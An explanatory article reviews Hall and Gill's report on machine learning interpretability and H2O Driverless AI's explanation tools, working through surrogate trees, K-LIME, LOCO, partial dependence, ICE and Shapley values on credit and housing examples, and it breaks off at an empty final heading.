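# Patrick Hall and Navdeep Gill's "An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability" and the explanation tools of H2O Driverless AI

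## The report, its authors and its basic terms

*An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018) is a short guide by Patrick Hall and Navdeep Gill to making predictive models understandable to people. It covers machine learning on tables of data, such as a model that a bank trains on past customers to predict which applicants will fail to repay their loans. O'Reilly Media published it on 28 March 2018. A heavily revised second edition, Hall and Gill (2019), followed on 19 August 2019 and has 54 pages, up from fewer than 40.

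Hall and Gill both worked for the software company H2O.ai. Hall was its senior director for data science products, taught graduate classes in data mining and machine learning at George Washington University, and had earlier worked at SAS Institute, which makes statistics software. Gill was a software engineer and data scientist who had come from Cisco and, before that, from several neuroscience labs. H2O.ai sold Driverless AI, a product that builds predictive models automatically and includes tools for explaining them. Hall and Gill worked on those tools, so they were writing about techniques their employer sold.

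Hall and Gill addressed a problem in regulated industries. Banks and insurers had relied for decades on linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results, so anyone can see from the weights how the model works. Neural networks often predict better, as do gradient boosting machines (GBMs), which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. But their formulas can't be read in the same way. US lenders can't simply switch to these models, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require them to give rejected applicants reasons in an adverse action notice, and Federal Reserve guidance known as SR 11-7 covers how banks document and check their models. Hall and Gill wrote in 2018 that analysts in these industries "often feel locked into" linear methods. By contrast, Google and Netflix had run search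 and film recommendations for years with little public demand to explain individual results.

Hall and Gill's example of a solution is NeuroDecision, a neural network for credit scoring that the credit bureau Equifax constrained so that it could still produce reasons for each decision. They call it "somewhat more accurate" than conventional regression but give no figure. They cite an Equifax blog post and an earlier O'Reilly report that Hall co-wrote, which are weak support for the central commercial promise.

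### From article to second edition

The framework is older than the report. On 15 March 2017, O'Reilly published *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*, a long survey by Hall, Ambati and Phan (2017), on its website. SriSatish Ambati was H2O.ai's chief executive, and Wen Phan ran customer engineering there. The survey covered methods ranging from plotting data to testing a finished model, and Hall and Gill later reused parts of it almost word for word.

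In September 2017 Hall, Gill, Phan and their colleague Megan Kurka described six of the techniques in *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI*, a manual for the company's product. H2O.ai still distributes the booklet. A copy dated June 2026 has a new description of the product, but it keeps the 2017 classification of techniques and a 2017 sentence telling users that they "may soon" be able to train a certain kind of constrained model. The new date is therefore not evidence that anyone has brought the booklet up to date.

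Software vendors helped to distribute both editions of the O'Reilly report. Dataiku, which sells data science software, gave away copies of the first edition with its name on the cover. The second edition (2019) came out of a collaboration between O'Reilly and H2O.ai, and its PDF opens with an advertisement for a 21-day free trial of Driverless AI. The trade site Datanami listed this edition in November 2019 with H2O.ai as its source.

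Under O'Reilly's policy for such arrangements, sponsors may see a high-level summary but do not approve content, and O'Reilly keeps the final say. This protects a text from a sponsor who wants changes, but it offers much less protection when the sponsor employs the authors. Still, the second edition never names Driverless AI outside the advertisement, and its lists of free software put H2O.ai's own library beside packages from Microsoft, IBM and many university groups. The company's interest is easiest to see on the last pages of both editions. There Hall and Gill argue that software which builds models automatically will spread across industries only if people can understand the results, which is also a fair description of the market for Driverless AI.

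### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Hall and Gill take the definition of their main term, interpretability, from the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who in 2017 described it as being able to explain something in terms that a person can understand. The definition is loose because it doesn't specify which person, and an explanation that a data scientist understands may be useless to a bank examiner or a rejected applicant. The second edition adds a test from Leilani Gilpin and colleagues, who write that you have a good explanation "when you can no longer keep asking why".

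The distinction Hall and Gill draw in 2019 between interpretable models and post hoc explanations is more useful in practice. An interpretable model, which they also call a white-box model, is one whose workings a person can read. Examples include linear models, decision trees, sets of business rules and newer designs such as the supersparse linear integer model, which a person can use by only adding, subtracting or multiplying a few numbers, much as a doctor scores a newborn's health. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that someone produces after training, usually because the model itself is unreadable. If a bank uses a small decision tree, it can follow a rejected applicant down the branches and see every test that led to the result. With a GBM made up of hundreds of trees, the bank has to run a second procedure to estimate which inputs mattered, and that estimate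 can be wrong.

Hall and Gill are not entirely consistent in how they use "interpretable". They say they will use it as an umbrella term for the whole field, yet two pages later they use it in the narrow sense, calling ordinary neural networks and GBMs "uninterpretable" but "at least partially explainable". They also say that interpretability comes in degrees and advise using more interpretable models wherever the stakes are high or the decisions affect people.

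### The taxonomy

In the 2017 article, Hall and colleagues proposed four criteria for classifying interpretability techniques, and both editions of the report keep them. Nearly every technique has its own table of ratings on these criteria, alongside a description and advice on when to use it.

An explanation's scope is global if it describes a model over a whole dataset, and local if it describes a single prediction or a small group of similar rows. Hall and Gill expect local explanations to be more accurate, because a short stretch of a complicated curve is more likely to be nearly straight than the whole curve. They recommend using both kinds.

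Another criterion is whether a technique works on any model. Model-agnostic techniques use only the model's inputs and predictions. The standard example is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a small linear model around one prediction. Model-specific techniques use the internals of one family of models, as Tree SHAP does with decision trees. Model-agnostic techniques are convenient, but they often rely on approximations that make them less accurate.

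Hall and Gill also classify techniques by whether they promote understanding, trust or both. Understanding comes from seeing how a model works or why it gave a particular answer. Trust, in the 2019 wording, grows from accuracy, fairness and security. This criterion does little to distinguish the techniques, because in table after table Hall and Gill say that a technique enhances trust when its output agrees with "human domain knowledge" or "reasonable expectations". An analyst whose expectations are wrong could therefore accept a bad model or reject a good one.

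The remaining criterion is complexity, which Hall and Gill rate on a three-step scale. They mention other measures, such as the number of weights or rules in a model, but prefer to look at the shape of the function that links inputs to prediction. A lender's model that predicts the risk of default from savings and other inputs illustrates the difference.

At the top of the scale, with high interpretability, are linear, monotonic functions:

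$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_P x_P$$

If $x_1$ is the savings balance in thousands of dollars and $\beta_1$ is −0.5, every extra thousand lowers the risk score by half a point, for every applicant and at every balance. (In logistic regression, which lenders commonly use, the sum gives the logarithm of the odds of default and not the probability itself, but the direction is just as fixed.)

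Nonlinear, monotonic functions come next, with medium interpretability. The first thousand dollars of savings might lower the risk score by two points and the fiftieth thousand by almost nothing, so no single coefficient describes the effect. But more savings can never raise the predicted risk. If $s$ is savings and $z$ is everything else about the applicant, then $f(s', z) \le f(s, z)$ whenever $s' > s$. Developers can train a GBM under this constraint.

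Unless constrained, most machine learning algorithms produce the nonlinear, non-monotonic functions at the bottom of the scale. Hall and colleagues use savings as an example. If the training data happen to include many people with large balances who defaulted, the model will learn that beyond some point more savings mean more risk. That pattern may exist only in the sample. A regulator may reject such a model whatever the data show, because it contradicts decades of lending experience.

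The description of the scale's middle step, nonlinear monotonic models, grew more cautious over time. The 2017 article calls these models "highly interpretable and often suitable" for regulated uses. In 2018 they are "interpretable and potentially suitable", and in 2019 only "fairly interpretable". The caution seems right, because a reader of a monotonic GBM can tell which way savings push the score but not how far, and the size of the effect can depend on all the other inputs. The scale also fits poorly with the category of white-box models. A small decision tree is easy to read but often non-monotonic, which would put it at the bottom, while a linear model with a thousand overlapping inputs is hard to read but ranks at the top. The scale makes sense as a guide to what a credit regulator will tolerate, but not as a general measure of readability.

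### Reason codes

Monotonic models matter so much to lenders because they make reason codes easy to produce. A reason code is a plain-text statement of which input pushed a prediction up or down, such as a short credit history counting against the applicant. Hall and colleagues describe one way to rank reason codes, the max-points-lost method. The lender compares the applicant with the ideal customer, the one at the highest point of the scoring function, and counts the points the applicant loses on each input. If an applicant loses 60 points for late payments, 40 for low savings and 15 for a short credit history, the lender reports those reasons in that order.

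Under a monotonic model, a person who got a loan could never have lower savings than a person who was refused if the two were alike in every other respect. The article goes too far by making this claim without that condition. An applicant with little in the bank and a spotless repayment record can still be approved when a wealthier applicant who pays late is refused.

In the second edition, Hall and Gill distinguish between the raw numbers that measure each input's contribution, the plain-text reason codes that come from those numbers, and the adverse action notice. For the notice, the lender must match the codes to legally acceptable grounds for refusal. Hall and Gill think the numbers and codes will supply what the notice needs "in many cases", which implies that sometimes they won't.

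### The credit card data

Many of the authors' examples use a public dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers from the machine learning repository of the University of California, Irvine. The task is to predict who will default on the next payment. The inputs include the credit limit (LIMIT_BAL), past bills, past payments and a set of columns for repayment status. The most important of these is PAY_0, the customer's most recent repayment status, where a value of 2 means a payment two months late. Columns with higher numbers, such as PAY_2 and PAY_3, cover earlier months. This order is easy to get wrong, and the Driverless AI booklet by Hall and colleagues mistakenly calls PAY_0 the "first" month's bill. The second edition gets the order right.

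The booklet illustrates every technique with the credit card data and adds examples from Titanic passenger records and house sales in King County, Washington. Both editions of the report link to a public collection of code that applies the methods to the credit card customers. But Hall and Gill simulated data from their own formula for the second edition's pictures of a surrogate model (a simple model trained to imitate a complex one) and of partial dependence (the average prediction as one input changes). This is a better test in one respect, because they knew which inputs truly interacted and could check whether the pictures showed it, which they couldn't do with real borrowers, for whom nobody knows the true formula.

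### What the second edition added

The first edition has 20 tables of techniques and the second has 24. One of the new tables covers accumulated local effects plots, which show how predictions change with one input. Unlike partial dependence, these plots remain reliable when inputs are strongly correlated.

The other three come from fairness, which had one general table in 2018 and has four in 2019. Disparate impact testing compares a model's predictions and errors across groups such as men and women. Reweighing gives people in different groups different weights in the training data. Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model, which is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions. Reject option classification changes the outcome for members of disadvantaged groups who fall close to the cut-off. Hall and Gill suggest that regulated firms take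 the simpler approach of training several models and choosing the one with the least disparate impact.

Hall and Gill also changed their advice on Shapley values, a way of dividing a prediction among its inputs. According to O'Reilly's catalogue page, their second edition "de-emphasizes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability".

The most valuable addition is a section on limitations. It covers the weaknesses of surrogate models and the use of explanations to make a biased model look fair or to steal a model. It also covers what the statistician Leo Breiman called the multiplicity of good models, the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which had its own section in 2018. The new argument is that an explanation alone does not justify trust. Hall and Gill support it with a GBM they trained to predict credit card default. Their explanations showed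 that the model relied far too heavily on PAY_0, the status of a customer's latest payment. When that payment was late, the model usually failed to predict that the next would be on time, and when it was on time, the model usually failed to predict a default. The explanations worked, but they revealed a model that no lender should rely on. Conversely, banks used neural networks to detect fraud for years before anyone had reliable ways to explain them, and trusted them because they worked.

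## Surrogate models and partial dependence in Driverless AI

In their 2017 booklet, Hall and colleagues use the customer in row 62 of the credit card data to demonstrate Driverless AI's explanation tools. This customer was two months behind on the most recent payment, had been two months behind in at least four of the five months before it, and then defaulted. The Driverless AI model had predicted a 0.740 probability of default.

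Most of those tools depend on surrogate models. An ordinary credit model is trained on customers' records to predict whether each customer defaulted. A surrogate is trained on the same records to reproduce the complex model's predictions. If $g$ is the complex model and $h$ the surrogate, the aim is $h(x) \approx g(x)$ for every customer $x$. An analyst who studies $h$ therefore learns about $g$, and learns about borrowers only where $g$ is right about them.

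### A flowchart of the model

Driverless AI's simplest surrogate is a small decision tree, which an analyst can read as a flowchart. In the tree for the credit card model, the top split is on PAY_0, the most recent repayment status, and PAY_0 appears again on the third level. Hall and colleagues infer from this that PAY_0 is probably the model's most important input. Inputs directly above and below each other in the tree probably interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

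Customers who made their two latest payments on time have the lowest predicted risk. Many customers follow this path, and the software draws it as a thick line. The much smaller group with the highest predicted risk was late in the most recent month and the fifth most recent, and paid less than 16,520 Taiwan dollars in the sixth. When an analyst selects a customer, such as the one in row 62, the software highlights that customer's path.

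A flowchart is useful only if it matches the model, so Driverless AI displays the tree's root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical gap between the tree's output and the model's. Hall and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.164 for a model of survival on the Titanic and 0.181 for a model of house prices in King County, and say both trees approximate their models well. That seems generous, since the Titanic tree typically differs from the model's probability by 16 percentage points. The house price model predicts the logarithm of the price, so an error of 0.181 corresponds to a price difference of nearly 20%.

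Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, got a closer fit on the credit card data. He trained a monotonic GBM and then a surrogate tree only three levels deep. The tree had an RMSE of 0.08 and an R² of 0.86, so it reproduced 86% of the variation in the GBM's predictions. These figures barely changed across three random subsets of the data.

Hall's tree also starts with PAY_0, and its riskiest path also runs through late payments in the most recent and fifth most recent months. But the last condition on that path is a small bill in the fourth most recent month, while in the booklet's tree it is a small payment in the sixth. Two models of the same customers produced trees that agree near the top and differ further down, so an analyst should put less weight on the lower branches.

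### K-LIME

A single small tree is a crude guide to one customer. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, instead creates artificial customers by altering the real one's values, runs them through the complex model, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to artificial customers who are close to the real one. In symbols, it looks for the $h$ that minimizes

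$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(g(z)-h(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(h), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an artificial customer, $D$ is its distance from the real customer $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty $\Omega(h)$ keeps the explanation short, usually by pushing the coefficients of minor inputs to zero.

K-LIME, the variant in Driverless AI, uses no artificial customers. It works as follows:

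1. Divide the training data into $K$ clusters of similar rows, using a standard algorithm called K-means.
2. In each cluster, fit a linear model to the complex model's predictions.
3. Try different values of $K$ and keep the one that gives the linear models the highest combined R².
4. Fit one global linear model to all the data, and use it for any cluster with fewer than 20 rows.

In the 2017 booklet, the formula for choosing $K$ measures R² against the customers' actual outcomes. This must be a slip, because a surrogate should match the model even where the model is wrong. In the copy dated June 2026, Hall and colleagues measure R² against the model's predictions.

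Using real rows avoids the problems of artificial customers, which can be unrealistic. Hall warns that large numbers of them can also distort the linear model's intercept. K-LIME fits its linear models in advance, so explaining a new customer takes almost no time and gives the same answer on every run. *DLIME* (2019), a method for medical diagnosis systems, also replaces random sampling with clusters of real rows to make explanations repeatable. The drawback is that K-LIME's clusters are not centred on the customer being explained. A customer at the edge of a cluster gets an explanation fitted largely to customers on the far side of it, while a very similar customer just across the boundary gets a different one.

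For row 62, K-LIME predicts 0.817. The prediction is the sum of an intercept and, for each input, a coefficient multiplied by the customer's value:

$$0.817 \approx \underbrace{0.418}_{\text{intercept}} + \underbrace{0.251}_{\text{PAY\_0}} + \underbrace{0.056}_{\text{PAY\_2}} + \underbrace{0.041}_{\text{PAY\_3}} + \underbrace{0.037}_{\text{PAY\_5}} + \underbrace{0.019}_{\text{PAY\_6}} - 0.005$$

The last term is what the remaining inputs must add up to. Driverless AI turns the largest contributions into reason codes, beginning with "PAY_0 = 2 months delayed". This late payment raises K-LIME's prediction by about 0.25, although Hall and colleagues describe this as a rise in the customer's probability of default itself.

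The booklet orders the smaller contributions inconsistently. After PAY_0, the order is PAY_2, PAY_3, PAY_5, PAY_6 in the equation but PAY_3, PAY_5, PAY_2, PAY_6 in the ranked list of reasons. A lender that reported three reasons would include PAY_2 only if it used the equation's order.

A bigger problem is that K-LIME's prediction of 0.817 is 0.077 higher than the real model's 0.740, and that error is larger than every contribution except PAY_0's. Hall and colleagues call the approximation acceptable and conclude that the contributions are "likely to be accurate". That is reasonable for PAY_0, but the error is too large to support any ranking of the other contributions.

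### Partial dependence and ICE

Partial dependence and individual conditional expectation (ICE) avoid this kind of error because they use the complex model directly. To find the partial dependence of the predictions on one input, an analyst sets that input to the same value $v$ in every row, leaves everything else alone, and averages the model's predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g\bigl(v,\; x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

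Here $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ means all of row $i$'s values except input $j$. (The booklet's sum runs to $P$, the number of inputs, but it should run to $N$, the number of rows.) Repeating the calculation for a range of values gives a curve. ICE is the same calculation for one row:

$$\mathrm{ICE}^{(i)}_j(v) = g\bigl(v,\; x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

The partial dependence curve is therefore the average of all the ICE curves.

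Hall and colleagues apply both to LIMIT_BAL, the credit limit, for values from 10,000 to 947,900 Taiwan dollars. The average predicted risk falls gradually as the limit rises. Row 62's curve lies well above the band of one standard deviation around the average. The model would predict a probable default whatever limit the bank gave this customer, which fits K-LIME's emphasis on late payments.

Banks give high limits to people they already consider safe, so the limit partly records an earlier judgement of risk. The average curve is therefore not a reason to raise limits. Hall notes that a real credit scoring model would be unlikely to use the limit, because it could leak information about the outcome.

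### Interactions and correlated inputs

An average can hide opposite effects. In this invented example, a lender has equal numbers of salaried and self-employed borrowers, and employment type is unrelated to loan length. The model predicts more risk on longer loans for salaried borrowers, because they have more time to lose their jobs, but less risk on longer loans for self-employed borrowers, because smaller instalments are easier to pay in a bad month.

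| Length of loan | Salaried (ICE) | Self-employed (ICE) | Average (partial dependence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 years | 30% | 10% | 20% |

The length of the loan affects the model's prediction for every borrower, but the ICE curves slope up for some and down for others. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves and is flat, so an analyst who saw only that curve would conclude that the length of the loan doesn't matter.

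ICE reveals that an interaction exists but not which other input is responsible. For that, Hall and Gill recommend looking at a surrogate tree as well, and in 2019 they demonstrated the combination on simulated data. Hall gives the formula. Each row has four inputs that matter and eight that are pure noise, and its label is 1 when

$$\text{num1}\cdot\text{num4} + |\text{num8}|\cdot\text{num9}^2 \ge 0.42$$

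and 0 otherwise, except that Hall switched about 15% of the labels at random. A GBM learned to predict the label.

The partial dependence curve for num9 is high at both ends and low in the middle, as the square in the formula would suggest. But between about −1 and 1, some ICE curves depart from it, mainly those of rows with high predictions. This is because when num9 is close to zero, the second product almost vanishes whatever num8 is, and the label depends on whether num1 times num4 reaches 0.42. Rows that meet this threshold keep a high prediction while the average falls. The surrogate tree has num8 and num9 next to each other, and for num9 between about −0.92 and 1.04 it also splits on num4 and num1. An analyst who didn't know the formula could have worked out most of its structure from the plot and the tree together.

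Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Large houses tend to have more bathrooms, but to compute partial dependence at eight bathrooms, the software puts eight bathrooms into every house in King County, including one with 290 square feet of living space. The training data included no such house, so the model's prediction for it is a guess, which is then included in the average. ICE has the same weakness. Hall and Gill suggest plotting a histogram of the input beside the curve to show where data are scarce. In the simulation, for example, values of num9 below -3 or above 3 are very rare. A histogram of one input can't reveal impossible combinations, though, since eight-bathroom houses and tiny houses both exist.

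Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which the statistician Daniel Apley proposed in 2016, deal with this by making only small changes to real rows, so they never use a prediction for a small house with eight bathrooms. They divide the input's range into short intervals. For houses with between two and three bathrooms, for example, the software computes how much each prediction changes when the bathroom count goes from two to three, and averages the changes. It then adds up the averages from one interval to the next to form a curve.

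Hall and Gill recommend ALE plots when a dataset has strong correlations or interactions. This is good advice for correlations, but ALE plots can hide interactions. In the loan example, the rise for salaried borrowers and the fall for the self-employed cancel out within every interval, so the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve. An analyst would still need ICE to see the interaction.

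### The house with no bathrooms

The cheapest house in the King County data has no bathrooms. To explain its predicted price, Hall and colleagues use another tool, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which removes one input and measures how far the prediction moves:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j(x) = g(x_{-j}) - g(x)$$

LOCO ranks inputs by how much the prediction changes when each is left out, and it ranks bathrooms first for this house. The ICE curve also shows that the number of bathrooms matters, since the predicted price rises as the software adds them. But bathrooms don't appear among K-LIME's reasons, because K-LIME multiplies each coefficient by the input's value, which is zero for bathrooms in this house.

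The missing bathrooms do affect K-LIME's prediction. In its global linear model, each bathroom adds 0.076 to the logarithm of the price. The most common number of bathrooms in the data is 2.5, and having none lowers the predicted price by about 17% compared with having 2.5. This effect is missing from the contributions because K-LIME measures each one from zero instead of from a typical house.

In a worked example in H2O.ai's online manual, *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, a credit score of 600 contributes 0.3 to the predicted risk of default. As with houses without bathrooms, the baseline is unrealistic, because the contribution is relative to a credit score of zero, which no applicant has. Shapley values, which Hall and Gill later preferred, avoid this problem by starting from the average prediction.

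### What agreement between the tools proves

Hall and colleagues advise users to look for findings that recur across several tools. For the customer in row 62, K-LIME's five main reasons are PAY_0, PAY_3, PAY_5, PAY_2 and PAY_6, and LOCO's are PAY_0, PAY_5, PAY_6, PAY_2 and the latest bill. The lists share four inputs, which Hall and colleagues conclude are "extremely likely" to be the most important for this customer.

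The evidence is weaker than it looks because LOCO's results also explain a surrogate, one trained on the same predictions as K-LIME and the surrogate tree. In the booklet, Driverless AI trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to imitate the complex model, then removes inputs from the forest rather than from the complex model itself. According to the later manual, K-means usually forms K-LIME's clusters from only the inputs that the random forest ranks highest, so an input that the forest wrongly ignores may not affect the clusters either.

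Disagreement between K-LIME and LOCO is also hard to interpret. The booklet says they "should align roughly", while the manual's *General Considerations* page says only that they "can". K-LIME is linear and ignores interactions, whereas LOCO is nonlinear and accounts for them, so a mismatch might mean that one of them is wrong or only that they measure different things. Agreement with partial dependence or ICE is better evidence, because in the booklet both are computed on the complex model itself.

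Even then, agreement between the tools only confirms what the model does. K-LIME, partial dependence and the surrogate tree all indicate that the King County model predicts lower prices for newer houses. In one branch of the tree, houses of at least 1,526 square feet have a predicted price of about $548,000 if they were built before 1944 and about $419,000 if they were built later. Hall and colleagues suggest that this may reflect something unique about the county and leave the question to local experts. But they had removed latitude, longitude and postal code from the data before training. If older houses tend to be in more expensive areas, the model may be using age as a substitute for location, and agreement between the tools would not reveal that.

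### How faithful are surrogates?

Hall and Gill say plainly in 2019 that there are "few, possibly no, theoretical guarantees" that a surrogate tree represents the model behind it. Hall's simulation gives an idea of how badly a linear surrogate can fail. Hall applied a version of LIME to three rows, with low, middling and high predictions from the GBM:

| Row's rank among predictions | GBM's prediction | LIME's prediction | R² of LIME's linear model |
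|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 90th percentile | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

For the row at the 90th percentile, LIME's prediction is 0.04 away from the GBM's, closer than K-LIME came for row 62. Yet the linear model explains just 40% of the variation around that row, and it gives the largest contribution to num2, which is pure noise. Tree SHAP, which computes Shapley values from the GBM's own trees, gave num2 only a small contribution to the same prediction. A surrogate can thus come close to the GBM's prediction while attributing it to the wrong inputs, so the match between 0.817 and 0.740 is weak evidence that row 62's reasons are correct.

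Hall's main remedy is to check R² or another measure of fit every time, along with the intercept, which can account for most of a prediction. Splitting inputs into ranges, or adding interactions suggested by a surrogate tree, can improve the fit. Cross-validation, which refits the surrogate on different parts of the data, gives a margin of error for each contribution, which would have been useful for row 62's smaller reasons. Hall also points out that a poor fit often means the model is extremely nonlinear in that region or has complicated interactions. Hall and Gill add that analysts probably shouldn't use a surrogate that fits badly or contradicts more direct methods.

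The most direct test of K-LIME came from the bank Wells Fargo. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, objected that K-means groups customers by their inputs and ignores how the model treats them. It can also produce different clusters from different starting points. Their alternative, LIME-SUP, uses a tree to divide the data wherever a single linear model fits the complex model badly. They compared it with their own implementation of K-LIME and measured how well each reproduced a GBM's predictions:

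| Data | R² of LIME-SUP | R² of the best K-LIME version |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Personal loans | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Home lending | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Hu and colleagues were testing their own method, LIME-SUP, and the conditions didn't favour K-LIME. The simulated data had no natural clusters, and they used as many clusters as their tree had branches, whereas Driverless AI would have searched for the best number. Still, in the simulation LIME-SUP fitted better even inside the clusters that K-means had formed. The loan result matters most for Driverless AI's customers, because it comes from real lending data with many inputs, and K-LIME missed about two-fifths of the variation.

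H2O.ai later added LIME-SUP to the product. An older manual page, *Interpreting a Model*, lists K-LIME as the default and LIME-SUP as the alternative. In the later manual, users have to turn K-LIME on themselves, although the same page still describes its graph as available by default. The company's product page, *H2O Driverless AI*, still advertises K-LIME alongside surrogate trees and partial dependence.

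*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys dozens of modified versions of LIME, many of which try to improve its fidelity or stability. *ABLE* (2025) defines fidelity as how accurately the local model matches the complex one near the chosen row, and stability as whether the explanation stays consistent when that row changes slightly or a new random sample is drawn. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that a more flexible local model had better fidelity than LIME, with lower and less variable error on diabetes and wine data.

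Results on stability are more mixed. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), LIME gave very consistent explanations for a model that detects faults in energy systems. LIME's explanations of a neural network that predicted energy use varied more for buildings near the boundary between two types.

Stability can also be misleading. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that LIME with a linear model or a simple tree scored close to a perfect 1.0 for stability, but usually had lower fidelity than a more flexible version. The stability scores were often high because the surrogates were too rigid to follow the complex model closely. These experiments didn't involve K-LIME, but the same caution applies to it because, once Driverless AI has fitted K-LIME's linear models, row 62 will get the same reasons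 every time, whether or not they are correct.

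## Shapley values and the reasons given for a decision

K-LIME's contributions for the customer in row 62 didn't add up to the model's prediction, and LOCO's don't have to either. Shapley values divide the model's own prediction among its inputs with nothing left over. Lloyd Shapley devised them in game theory to split a joint payoff among cooperating players. Several researchers had already applied the idea to models, treating the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff, before Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought those methods and LIME into one framework, called SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

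The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are available. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

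Take an invented applicant with a late payment and low savings. The predicted risk of default is 0.20 with neither input, 0.50 with only the late payment, 0.30 with only the low savings, and 0.70 with both. Two inputs can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Late payment adds | Low savings add |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment first | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Low savings first | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.15 |

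The Shapley values add up to 0.50, which equals the rise from 0.20 to 0.70. Removing one input at a time, as LOCO does, gives effects of 0.40 and 0.20, which total 0.60. The two inputs together raise the risk by 0.10 more than the sum of the increases each produces alone, and LOCO counts that extra 0.10 twice. The Shapley calculation gives half of it to each input.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values divide a prediction into a sum while satisfying three properties. The contributions add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A missing input has a contribution of zero (missingness). If a change to the model makes an input matter more, whatever other inputs are present, that input's contribution doesn't fall (consistency).

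### Leaving an input out

A trained model expects a value for every input, so it isn't obvious what $v(S)$ should be. One option is to train a new model for every group of inputs, which is expensive and no longer explains a single model. Lundberg and Lee use an average instead:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[g(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

This is the average prediction over all customers when no inputs are available, and over customers with the same late payment when only that input is available.

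K-LIME gave the house with no bathrooms a bathroom contribution of zero, and this baseline corrects that. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of input $j$ is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the coefficient multiplied by the input's difference from its average. If the average house had two bathrooms, K-LIME's coefficient of 0.076 would give a house with none a contribution of −0.152.

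Calculating Shapley values exactly is slow because each new input doubles the number of groups. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million groups, and each needs its own average. Lundberg and Lee's general shortcut, Kernel SHAP, samples some of the groups and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. This is LIME with different weights, which they chose so that the coefficients are Shapley values. Kernel SHAP works on any model but is still slow and approximate.

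### Tree SHAP

In June 2017, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* introduced a much faster method for models made of decision trees. To find $v(S)$, the algorithm sends the customer down each tree, taking the customer's branch when a split uses an available input and both branches when the input is missing. It weights the two branches by the share of training rows that went each way.

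Repeating this for every group takes time proportional to $TL2^M$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves per tree and $M$ the number of inputs. Tree SHAP handles all the groups in one pass by tracking the proportion of groups of each size that reaches each leaf. It takes time proportional to $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the depth of the trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, report a time of 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs. For that model, Tree SHAP replaces the factor $2^M$, which is about $10^{30}$, with $D^2$, which is 100.

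They also show why consistency matters, using two small trees that score a patient's risk of disease. In Model A the score is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, so cough matters more there. They compare Shapley values with an older method by Ando Saabas, which follows a patient down the tree and credits each split with the change in the average score:

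| Patient with both symptoms | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, Saabas | 20 | 40 |
| Model A, Shapley | 30 | 30 |
| Model B, Saabas | 40 | 25 |
| Model B, Shapley | 30 | 35 |

Under the Saabas method, cough's share drops from 40 in Model A to 25 in Model B, even though Model B relies on cough more. This happens because Model B splits on cough first. Hall and Gill list this method in both editions under the name of its software, treeinterpreter. Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the credit in Model A, and the most popular answer was an equal split. This is mild support for Shapley values, since the two symptoms play identical roles in Model A and an equal split is the easy choice.

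### The change of advice

The Driverless AI booklet came out three months after the tree method, and its six techniques don't include Shapley values. In 2018 Hall and Gill put them last among five ways to generate reason codes, calling them a "promising newer technique" and warning that the calculation could be slow, especially outside XGBoost, a library for building GBMs.

In 2019 Hall and Gill wrote "Use Shapley if you can" and even suggested that readers consider designing a project around Shapley values and tree-based models. The mathematics hadn't changed since the first edition, but more libraries had fast built-in support for Shapley values. The second edition lists H2O.ai's own library and Microsoft's LightGBM alongside XGBoost. Hall and Gill still recommend LIME for short explanations that use only a few inputs, and LOCO or LIME variants where speed matters most.

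Hall and Gill go too far when they say, in discussing the multiplicity of good models, that Shapley values "do often account for perturbations of numerous similar models". Tree SHAP averages over groups of inputs within one trained model, so if the lender retrains and gets a different model with the same accuracy, the Shapley values can change too.

### From Shapley values to an adverse action notice

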